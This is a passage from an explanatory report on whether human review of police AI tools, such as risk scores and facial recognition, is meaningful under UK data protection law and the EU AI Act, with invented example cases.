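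Green's demand for evidence is reasonable, but applying it strictly would be slow. Dane County's final results arrived more than six years after its trial began, and a court that waited that long might miss out on a useful tool. The county's original plan was a good compromise, since it used the score in half of its hearings to learn whether it worked. The county would have done better to keep to that plan until it had the results.

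### What carries over to faster police decisions

If a police force reports that its officers accept 75% of an AI tool's suggestions, that reveals little about the tool's influence unless the force also knows what they would have done without it. The force could find out by hiding a custody score from officers in a random sample of cases, as Dane County did. Doing this with gun alerts would be unsafe because, if nobody else is watching the cameras, hiding a real alert removes the only warning.

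Fear of blame probably affects police officers more than judges. A judge who releases a defendant has a legal duty to weigh both sides, and any new crime may come weeks later. An officer who dismisses a gun alert could be responsible for a shooting within minutes. The wording of the alert could matter a lot, because an armed response is harder to justify after "possible object, unconfirmed" than after "gun detected".

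On the street, a person stopped after a face alert can usually show who they are, so the missing outcomes are those of the people officers let walk past. But a custody officer who refuses bail after a charge, like a judge who refuses it, cannot find out what the person would have done if released.

The judges' willingness to disagree with the scores is the finding least likely to carry over to policing. They had been making the same decision for years before they had scores, they heard from both sides, and the score mostly summarised a criminal record they could read for themselves. An officer who receives a face match or a gun alert often has no other information. In February 2025 Green told the Financial Times that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School (2025). A custody sergeant could still write down a decision before opening a score,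 but an officer can't form an independent view of an alert when it is the only reason to look.

Police pilots also tend to be short. If Travis County had tested its scores for only eight weeks, it would have reported fewer people in jail without learning that the effect soon disappeared.

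## The United Kingdom's test of "meaningful human involvement"

UK data protection law treats a police decision as automated if no human was meaningfully involved in making it, even if an officer signed it off. The test is in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. Parliament inserted these sections through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and they have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

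### What the four sections require

Under section 50A, a decision is "based solely on automated processing" if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. It is "significant" if it has an adverse legal effect, or a similarly significant adverse effect, on the person concerned. An arrest or a refusal of bail is clearly significant because it changes the person's legal status.

Sections 50B and 50C apply only to police decisions with adverse effects, whereas the UK GDPR, the general data protection law for businesses and most public services, covers decisions with any legal effect. The two sections would therefore not apply if software released a suspect automatically, although the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) would still require a custody officer to make that decision.

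Section 50C requires safeguards for decisions that are both significant and solely automated. The police must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the decision. A force that provides these safeguards may generally leave the decision to software.

Section 50B is stricter about "sensitive processing", which includes using biometric data to identify someone and using data about health or ethnic origin. If a decision rests even partly on such data, the police may leave it entirely to software only if the person has explicitly consented to all the processing behind it, or if the law requires or authorises the decision. Suspects are rarely free to refuse consent, so the police will nearly always need legal authority.

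A face match used to identify a suspect therefore falls under the stricter rule, while a risk score based on criminal records usually doesn't. Durham's HART tool might have been an exception, since one of the neighbourhood types it used was "Asian Heritage".

None of these protections applies if a human was meaningfully involved. If a custody officer properly considered a risk score when making a decision, the suspect has no right under section 50C to learn that the score existed. Forces therefore have a reason to describe every process as human-led. The Act doesn't define "meaningful". It only requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means automated evaluation of things like a person's behaviour or reliability.

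Section 50D lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful involvement through regulations that both Houses of Parliament approve. They could, for example, decide whether a quick glance at an alert counts. They can also add to the four safeguards or tighten them, but they cannot remove any.

The intelligence services have a much weaker test. Their decisions count as "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, so a decision would not count if an official could have intervened but never looked at it. This could also matter to the police. According to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), forces can follow the intelligence services' data protection rules on joint operations if national security makes this necessary and the Home Secretary approves.

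### How the earlier law differed

Until February 2026, section 49 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, in the part on *Law enforcement processing*, barred a force from taking a significant decision by automated means alone unless the law required or authorised it. Section 50, as Parliament first passed it, gave the person subject to such a decision some rights.

| | Sections 49 and 50 | Sections 50A to 50D |
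|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions using ordinary data | Only if required or authorised by law | Allowed, with safeguards |
| Automated decisions using sensitive data | Only if required or authorised by law | Only if required or authorised by law, or with explicit consent |
| Meaning of "solely automated" | No definition | No meaningful human involvement |
| Telling the person | In writing, as soon as reasonably practicable | "Information", with no set form or deadline |
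| Human reconsideration | If the person asked within a month | If the person asks, or without a request where the force withholds the safeguards |

The new law changes little for face matching, where the old ban survives with an exception for consent. It loosens the rules much more for custody scores. A force once needed legal authority to let software decide who joins a diversion scheme, and now mostly needs to provide the safeguards. However, the old sections never defined "solely", so a force could more easily argue that any human participation took a decision outside them.

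### Human reconsideration after the decision

A force can withhold all four safeguards if it must do so to avoid obstructing an official or legal inquiry, to avoid prejudicing the prevention, investigation or prosecution of crime, or to protect public security, national security, or other people's rights and freedoms. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

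The government's online summary of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* calls this an exemption for "certain, limited, reasons", while the ICO tells police forces that the reconsideration is a new safeguard. Both descriptions are partly right. The person gets a human review without asking for one, but may not know about the decision, in which case they can't tell the reviewer what is wrong with it. The reasons are also less limited than the summary suggests, because preventing and investigating crime covers most of what the police do. The word "required" provides the best protection, because a force has to show that it needed to withhold the safeguards, and saving time wouldn't be enough.

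The exemption doesn't remove the stricter rule on sensitive data, so a force still needs consent or legal authority to make a significant decision based on a face match alone. It also doesn't replace PACE. Under *Roberts v Jones*, a missed detention decision is not excused even if it would have gone the same way. If software authorised a detention overnight, an inspector who reconsidered it the next morning could not make the earlier detention lawful.

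The Act sets no maximum time for "as soon as reasonably practicable", whereas American police have 48 hours to get a judge's finding after an arrest without a warrant. The Act also doesn't specify whether the decision takes effect in the meantime, whether a different officer must reconsider it, or whether anyone must tell the person the result.

### What the Information Commissioner counts as meaningful

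The most detailed official explanation is the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making. To be meaningfully involved, a person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
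- take into account the data and other factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should assess every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record how the human was involved.

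The ICO published this guidance as a draft on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May (ICO, 2026). It doesn't cover policing. The introduction, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026), says that the guidance is specifically about the UK GDPR and refers police forces to a separate guide.

In July 2026 the ICO's guide *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making* still described the old ban and carried a notice that it was under review. But its advice to the police was that human intervention requires careful analysis of all the available input and output data, "rather than just a token review", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

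Both laws define "solely automated" in the same words, so a police force would be sensible to follow the draft guidance. But it could not be sure that the ICO would apply every detail to an arrest in the street. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, under regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026), expected the code later that year. Policing examples in the code would help forces, since the draft guidance uses examples such as bank accounts, benefits and video games.

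The ICO objected to token reviews long before the new Act. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO had warned that reviewers must not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) still found evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Three invented decisions

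Suppose an operator of live facial recognition cameras has the authority to reject alerts but accepts every one within two seconds, and colleagues in the street detain whoever the operator names. Under the ICO's criteria, this is probably a solely automated decision, because two seconds is too short to consider whether the resemblance could be due to the lighting or to the person's brother being on the watchlist.

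The acceptance rate alone would be weaker evidence. If 3% of alerts are wrong, as in Western Australia's trial, even a perfect checker has about a 40% chance of rightly accepting 30 alerts in a row, and about a 5% chance of rightly accepting 100. A force could learn more by recording how long each check takes and occasionally inserting a false match to see whether the operator notices.

If the decision is solely automated, it also breaks the stricter rule unless the law authorises it. The Act doesn't specify whether general police powers are enough. That seems unlikely, since most powers to detain someone require an officer to have reasonable grounds, but a court would have to decide. The decision would not be solely automated if the officers in the street asked for the person's name and checked it before detaining anyone, because their involvement would be meaningful however careless the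 operator had been. The Act refers only to involvement "in the taking of the decision", so when several people handle an alert, a court must first work out which of them took the decision.

Suppose a custody officer is deciding whether to bail a man after charge. She reads the file, sees a "high" risk score and refuses bail. She has the evidence, time and authority to disagree with the score, so her involvement looks meaningful. But if she was about to grant bail until she saw the score, profiling strongly influenced the decision. The Act requires her force to consider that influence but sets no limit on it. The better reading is probably that she still made the decision, because otherwise even a careful officer's involvement would not count as meaningful whenever a score persuaded her.

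The ICO's training criterion could be harder for a custody officer to meet. Nobody could follow the millions of decision points in HART, so no officer would qualify if "understanding the system's logic" meant tracing how it reached a score. A more practical standard would require her to know what the score predicts and how often it is wrong. Most of HART's high ratings were wrong, and an officer who didn't know that could hardly give one the right weight.

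In the third case, a program refuses a suspect a place on a scheme like Checkpoint, which lets people avoid prosecution. The program issues the refusal at 8 p.m., and an inspector reviews it at 9 a.m. the next day. If the refusal took effect that evening, it was solely automated, and the inspector's review can't change that. Losing the chance to avoid a conviction is probably a significant adverse effect.

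The refusal may still be lawful. If the program used no sensitive data, the force can let it decide, as long as the suspect gets the four safeguards. The morning review replaces those safeguards only if one of the listed reasons requires it, and telling a suspect that he has been turned down seems unlikely to prejudice an investigation. If the program considered his drug dependence or mental health, it used health data, and the force would need his explicit consent or legal authority.

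The force could avoid most of this by having the program recommend a refusal and the inspector decide at nine. The inspector would do the same work, and nothing would be decided against the suspect overnight.

### A human in the loop "in name only"

The ICO's police guide states that solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes are "rarely used" in law enforcement. That is true only if the officers who approve AI outputs are meaningfully involved, and a June 2026 study suggests that many aren't.

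*The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement* (Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues, 2026) examines how the police, prosecutors and courts in England and Wales use probabilistic AI. The interim report, *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Lawal and colleagues, 2025), gives facial recognition, risk prediction and large language models as examples. The team mapped the tools and, between May 2025 and January 2026, interviewed police officers, officials, lawyers, oversight bodies, academics and technology companies.

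The project, led by Northumbria University, found 70 tools, of which 27 were in live use, and 52% came from commercial suppliers. The university says the principle that a person reviews AI outputs and remains accountable for them often exists in name only and gives a false sense of assurance.

Interviews are good evidence that people inside the system distrust a safeguard, and the range of professions interviewed makes it less likely that the finding came from one disgruntled group. But interviews can't show how often officers miss an error, or how many of the 70 tools have a reviewer who would fail the legal test. To find out, researchers would have to watch officers at work or plant errors for them to catch.

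Statewatch's *England and Wales* names some of the tools on the map. West Yorkshire Police use Corvus IOM Case, which scores how likely an individual is to reoffend. Lincolnshire Police use CESIUM to search their systems for children at risk of exploitation. Other tools predict burglaries or estimate the chance that police will solve a minor assault.

If an officer closes every investigation that software rates as hopeless, those decisions may be solely automated under the Act. The person harmed is the victim, who might argue that losing an investigation is as serious as a legal effect. The Act does not settle whether it is, and the victim may never learn that a prediction was involved.

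The researchers also warn that people may stop checking a tool as it approaches perfect accuracy. An officer who checks ten outputs a day will encounter a mistake about once a day if the tool is wrong one time in ten, but only about once every five months if it is wrong one time in a thousand.

Linking tools together makes this worse. If one program transcribes an interview, another summarises the transcript and a third drafts the case file, and each makes a serious error in 1% of cases, about 3% of files will contain at least one. An officer who carefully compares the file with the summary could still miss every error in the transcript. The ICO's draft criteria require the reviewer to consider the data behind a decision, but don't specify whether that means the recording or the summary.

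Reviewers also need to know enough to disagree with the AI. According to Statewatch, William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, has said that forces acquire technology "without fully understanding the capabilities". LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'* reports that in November 2026 Marina Ahmad, a member of the London Assembly, warned that new recruits who leave trawling through evidence to AI may never learn to check its results, because officers learn to judge evidence partly by doing that work. She recommends that recruits keep doing some of it by hand.

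### The police leadership and the case for a standards body

Police leaders want to adopt AI quickly and keep humans responsible for it. In June 2026 the government launched PoliceAI, a national centre with £75 million over three years. According to the Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the centre will test tools that sort and summarise digital evidence in up to ten forces, then extend them to every force in 2027. The College of Policing hosts the centre, and its head, Andy Marsh, wants tools tested rigorously and then spread "like wildfire".

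Alex Murray, PoliceAI's interim director, is more cautious about AI in court statements. "We need to slow it down a bit," he said, according to IBTimes UK. He sees more promise in uses whose risks are easier to manage, such as searching security footage or sparing officers from viewing child abuse images.

In practice, each force decides how much human review is enough. The College of Policing's *Governance* (2025) says forces should not deploy AI without ethical scrutiny, and strongly encourages independent ethics committees for high-risk tools. But these committees only advise the chief constable, who makes the decision.

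The Act places its duties on the force, but an individual officer can face discipline for using AI wrongly. In October 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police complaints watchdog, warned chief constables that officers could commit misconduct without realising it if AI policies were unclear. It was running two investigations into alleged gross misconduct involving AI, and said policies must be "not just a tick box". Luck, in *Police officers at risk of accidentally committing misconduct by using AI inappropriately*, also reports judicial advice that a human must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output. This advice is stricter than the test in sections 50A to 50D, which doesn't mention verification.

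PoliceAI has promised a public register of police AI, and the first version is due in autumn 2026, according to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026). Statewatch points out that the register may leave out information exempt from freedom of information requests, and that chief constables apparently won't be legally obliged to complete it. A register could help a suspect find out whether anyone had checked the tool used on him if it included who reviews each tool's output, what they see and how many errors they have missed in tests. A list of tools alone would be of little use for this.

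The law reform organisation JUSTICE wants an independent body to set mandatory national standards, covering both technical matters and governance. JUSTICE's *New standards body needed to stop 'AI wild west' in policing* (2025) proposes that the body also help forces test tools against these standards and include a citizens' panel. The standards would be statutory codes, like those of the Forensic Science Regulator. Murray backs the call for a central body, and said that without considered standards policing faced "fragmented approaches and inconsistent safeguards".

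A standards body could refuse to approve a tool until a force had measured how many planted errors its reviewers caught, a measurement that neither the Act nor the ICO's draft requires. It could also settle questions too detailed for Parliament, such as whether a reviewer must see the original recording. It would not by itself make an officer look at an alert for longer than two seconds.

The campaign group Liberty would instead give PoliceAI the power to regulate. That would be quicker, since the centre already exists and has technical staff. But ministers have asked PoliceAI to get these tools into every force by 2027, so it would be judging its own pilots, a conflict of interest that an independent body would not have.

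## The European Union's rules on prior authorisation and double verification

The United Kingdom tests whether a human was meaningfully involved in a decision. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) has more specific rules for face searches, which set out who must approve certain searches, how late the police may request approval, and how many people must confirm a match. The rule on live searches already applies, but the rules on recorded images and double checks will not apply before December 2027.

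The rule on live searches is in Article 5 of the Act, which appears with this year's changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rule on recorded images is in the European Commission's *Article 26*, and the rule on confirming a match is in its *Article 14*.

| | Live search (Article 5) | Search of recorded images (Article 26(10)) | Confirming a match (Article 14(5)) |
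|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | A judge or an independent administrative authority | A judge or an administrative authority whose decisions courts can review | Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| When | Before the search; in urgent cases the police must ask within 24 hours | Before the search, or the police must ask within 48 hours | Before anyone acts on the match |
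| Main exception | None, apart from the extra time in urgent cases | The first identification of a possible suspect | Where a law finds the rule disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum |
| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

A search with a short delay still counts as live, so the police can't avoid the stricter rule by waiting a minute before comparing the faces.

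### When the police may search live

Article 5 of the Act bans live face searches by police in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use them to look for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use them to prevent an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use them to look for a suspect, but only if the offence is listed in the Act and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

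The list of offences includes murder, rape and kidnapping but not shoplifting. The European Commission's *Recital 33*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, refers to this combination of a list and a sentence threshold. Because maximum sentences differ between countries, the same conduct could justify a live search in one member state but not in another. A draft from November 2023 set the threshold at five years and gave the police 48 hours to seek late approval, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade off for prohibitions*. The final Act covers more offences than that draft and gives the police less time to seek approval.

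The police may use a live search only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". The judge must be satisfied, from objective evidence or clear indications, that the search is necessary and proportionate, and must limit its duration, its area and the people it targets. London's watchlists, which average more than 15,000 people, would be very hard to fit within these limits.

Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification: Much ado about nothing?* (2024) argues that the Act still allows broad use of live searches. The terrorism exception gives some support to this view because it covers a threat that is only "foreseeable", which a police force might claim about almost any large event in a capital city. A judge would then have to insist on evidence about that particular event.

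Article 5 leaves each member state to decide whether its police may carry out live searches, and a state can allow them for fewer purposes than the Act does. A state that allows them must pass a law on how the police apply for authorisation and who supervises them. The Act doesn't list the states that have done this, so anyone who wants to know whether a country's police may search live has to check its national law.

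Recital 33 also preserves the power of police and border officers to check someone's identity in that person's presence. An officer who photographs a man in front of her and searches a database for his face may therefore not need a judge's approval, even though the man may be no more able to refuse than someone walking past a camera.

### An invented kidnapping

Suppose a man forces a nine-year-old girl into a van on a Saturday in October 2030, when all three rules apply in full. The member state has passed a law that allows live searches for abducted children and has not exempted its police from the two-person rule.

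| Time | What happens | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 16:30 | A witness sees the girl near the central station; a train leaves at 17:00 | The police ring the duty judge, who doesn't answer |
| Saturday 16:40 | The police start a live search for her face on the station cameras | None yet, because of the urgency |
| Saturday 16:52 | The system reports a match on platform 4 | Two trained people separately confirm it |
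| Saturday 16:55 | Officers find the girl; the man runs away | None for approaching them |
| Saturday 18:00 | The duty judge rings back | The police apply at once; the final deadline is Sunday 16:40 |
| Sunday 09:00 | Detectives search a database for the unknown man, using a still from the station | No authorisation for the search; two people confirm the match |
| Sunday 14:00 | With a name, but no idea where he is, detectives search recordings from other stations for his face | Authorisation beforehand, or an application by Tuesday 14:00 |

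The Act doesn't specify when the 24-hour and 48-hour periods begin. In the table, each period runs from the start of the search, which is the natural reading.

The police could start without a judge's authorisation on Saturday only because the case was urgent. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*, the need for the search must make it "effectively and objectively impossible" to get authorisation first. Police who can't reach a judge 20 minutes before a train leaves probably meet this test, but a detective who is too busy to fill in the form does not. Police in a country with a judge on call all night would seldom need the exception.

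Both deadlines limit how long the police have to apply for authorisation, but the Act sets no deadline for the judge's decision. If the girl had not been at the station and the judge had taken until Monday to decide, a live search could have run all weekend. The American 48-hour limit is stricter in this respect because it applies to the judge's finding. A member state could set its own deadline for the judge.

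It is also odd that the police don't have to show urgency to search recordings before they have approval, since recorded footage can usually wait. They can search on Sunday and apply on Tuesday, for example, as long as they don't delay unduly.

If the judge refuses on Saturday evening, the police must stop searching immediately and delete the data and the results. Recital 35 exempts material lawfully obtained under another law, so the station could presumably keep its ordinary recordings. The rule prevents the police from benefiting from a search they should not have made. But if the system had first flagged a different child, and officers had held her father against a wall, the police would also have to delete the false match, which he would have wanted for his complaint.

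Preparation matters too. A force must have completed an assessment of the effects on people's fundamental rights before a judge can authorise a search. In an emergency it can postpone entering the system in an EU database, but Article 5 gives no similar permission to postpone the assessment. A force that first thinks about this when a child disappears is too late. (At present the duty is rather unclear, because the article that sets out what the assessment must contain is itself among the postponed rules.)

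### The first search for a suspect

Under Article 26(10) of the AI Act, police do not need authorisation to use a post-remote biometric identification system for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if the identification is based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence, such as footage of the crime.

This exemption covers the kind of search that led to the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams near Detroit and Alvi Choudhury in Southampton. Even if the Act had applied, no judge would have had to approve either search.

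There is a reasonable case for the exemption. English and Welsh forces alone make more than 300,000 search requests a year, and a judge reviewing an application before the search had produced a name would have little to assess except the picture. The harm comes later, when the police act on a name. A judge who reviewed the candidate list and the other evidence before approving an arrest would do more good than one who approved the search.

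When Article 26(10) requires approval for a search of recorded images, it is less strict about who can give it than the rules for live searches, which require an administrative authority to be independent. Under Article 26(10), the authority's decision must be binding and open to review by a court, but the article doesn't mention independence. A member state might therefore try to give the job to a senior official close to the police.

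Other parts of the article also apply to the first search. The police may never search recordings in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. They must record every use in the police file, which would help people like Choudhury learn how officers found them. They must also send annual reports to the national regulators, though the article doesn't require these to state how many arrests were mistaken.

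Article 5 also bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. Police in Cleveland used such a database when they searched for a murder suspect with Clearview AI.

### Decisions based solely on the output

For both live and recorded searches, the AI Act forbids police from taking a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on the output" of the system. An arrest has such an effect, but approaching a person the system has matched and asking their name normally doesn't. Their answer could give officers grounds for arrest that don't depend on the match.

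An older rule covers all automated police decisions. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal courts, requires member states to ban decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A state can make exceptions by law, but it must provide safeguards, at least the right to have a human intervene. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as biometrics, need suitable protective measures. The Directive also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of such data. Britain had similar rules until February 2026.

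The AI Act is stricter than the Directive in that it has no exception for national laws, so a parliament could not authorise arrests on a live match alone. But the Directive, unlike the Act, also covers decisions that significantly affect someone without changing their legal position, as half an hour of questioning in the street might.

The word "solely" weakens both rules. In Williams's case, the police also had an identification from the security contractor, who had only repeated the software's comparison. Even so, a court might well have found that the police did not rely solely on the software. Detroit's current requirement for independent evidence would have protected Williams better.

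Article 5 also uses the word "solely", but more effectively. It bans the use of an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit an offence if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Here "solely" describes the assessment rather than the decision, so a profiling tool like Durham's HART would apparently fall under the ban even if a custody officer took great care over the final decision.

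The ban exempts systems that support a human's assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, where that assessment already rests on verifiable facts. This exception is sensible, but it would not obviously cover HART, which forecast suspects' future behaviour rather than assessing whether they had committed the offence for which they were arrested.

### What a reviewer of automated matches must do

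The AI Act doesn't define how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. The nearest guidance is a case about air travel, *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2022. A Belgian human rights group had challenged a directive under which computers look for terrorists and serious criminals in the booking records of passengers flying into and out of the EU. According to European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*, the directive requires a person to review every match individually.

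*Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, puts the share of wrong matches at five in six. EDRi regretted that the Court nevertheless upheld the directive. The judges did so partly because humans review the matches. In a passage quoted by Verfassungsblog (2023), they held that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification".

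Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* explains that these rules must contain objective criteria for verifying whether a match is valid. The review must keep both false matches and discriminatory results from reaching the authorities that would act on them. When the administrative procedure is over, the passenger must know the relevant facts and be able to decide whether to go to court.

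The Court also requires the software's criteria for flagging passengers to be fixed in advance and open to data protection officers and regulators. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-817/19* (2022), the ruling bars self-learning systems that change the assessment without human review. If nobody can explain why a program flagged a passenger, the reviewer cannot verify the result, and the passenger has little basis for challenging it.

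The airports depend heavily on these reviewers. If the computers produce 600 matches, about 500 are wrong. Suppose the reviewers reject 95% of the wrong ones and keep all 100 that are right. They would pass on 125 names, and one in five would belong to the wrong person. That is a great improvement, but officers should still not treat a reviewed match as certain.

The ruling is about passenger records and doesn't directly bind a detective who has a face match. But the judges based it on fundamental rights that also limit EU rules on policing, so other courts could well apply the same reasoning. That reasoning would usefully add to the British guidance, which concentrates on whether the reviewer has the training and authority to disagree, because a reviewer also needs to know what to look for. Detroit's new rules spell this out.

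### The two-person rule and its exemption

Article 14(5) applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a compliance guide, describes this as the only place where the Act specifies the number of human overseers.

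Much of Article 14 is about how companies design their systems. They must identify oversight measures and build them into the product where technically feasible. A supplier could, for example, make the software withhold a person's name until two people had pressed "confirm". That would be an improvement on Baltimore County's gun alerts, which reached a school principal before safety staff had checked them. Article 14 also requires designs that help overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, though people can be aware of this bias and still defer to the computer.

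The exemption applies to law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, "where Union or national law considers the application of this requirement to be disproportionate". A police force can't exempt itself, because the exemption has to be made in law. But Article 14 sets no criteria for that law, so a parliament could exempt all police work at once.

The best argument for an exemption from double verification is speed. The officers on platform 4 had eight minutes before the train left. A small force may have only one trained person on duty at night, and the girl could leave the city before a second is woken to check the match. An officer who can speak to the person can also check their identity better that way than by looking again at the same two photographs. At a border, the officer can normally check the traveller's passport.

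However, a wrong identification does some of its worst damage in these four areas, where people can lose their freedom or their chance of asylum. The second check also need not take long. Nothing in Article 14(5) prevents the camera operator from being one of the two people, and the other could view the images from a different city. The argument about speed mostly fails for recorded images, as in the Detroit case, where the police had ten months to make a second check.

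The second person may add less than the rule assumes, because two people who compare the same pair of similar faces tend to make the same mistake. The experiment by Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin also suggests that the second person will lean towards a verdict they already know. In the rule, "separately" should therefore mean that neither person sees the other's answer.

The passport experiments showed that reviewers' skill matters at least as much as their number, and Article 14(5) requires competence and training. It also requires authority, which *EU AI Act human oversight* interprets as the power to overrule the system without asking permission. On that reading, an officer lacks authority if their manager treats every rejected match as an exception to investigate.

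A national law could deal with most of these points by exempting only live searches in which someone is in immediate danger and a second trained person isn't available in time. The police would still have to get a second confirmation before an arrest that could wait. An exemption for all police work would be much harder to justify, because it would also remove the double check for a detective working from a month-old recording, who has time to get one.

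### Which rules apply now

The ban on live searches, with its exceptions and its requirement for a judge's authorisation, has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August that year. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. This may mean that the police are complying or nobody is checking. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive has been part of the EU's rules for police since 2018.

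The other two rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The Omnibus attributes the delay mainly to the lateness of technical standards and of the national bodies that would assess the systems. This is a fair reason to give companies more time to design their products, but a poor one for postponing Article 26(10). A detective can ask a judge for permission, and two officers can look at a photograph separately, without a technical standard.

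The Omnibus also changed the Act's general duty on AI training. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level of it. The Act's stricter requirement that people who confirm face matches be competent does not take effect until the postponed rules apply.

Many police forces will have longer to comply, because the postponed rules apply to a system already in use before 2 December 2027 only after a significant change in its design, or from 2 August 2030 if it is intended for public authorities. A force that starts using face-search software in November 2027 and doesn't change the design could, for more than two and a half years, keep acting on matches that only one person has confirmed. Its government could stop this sooner, since Article 26(10) lets member states pass stricter laws on searches of recorded images.
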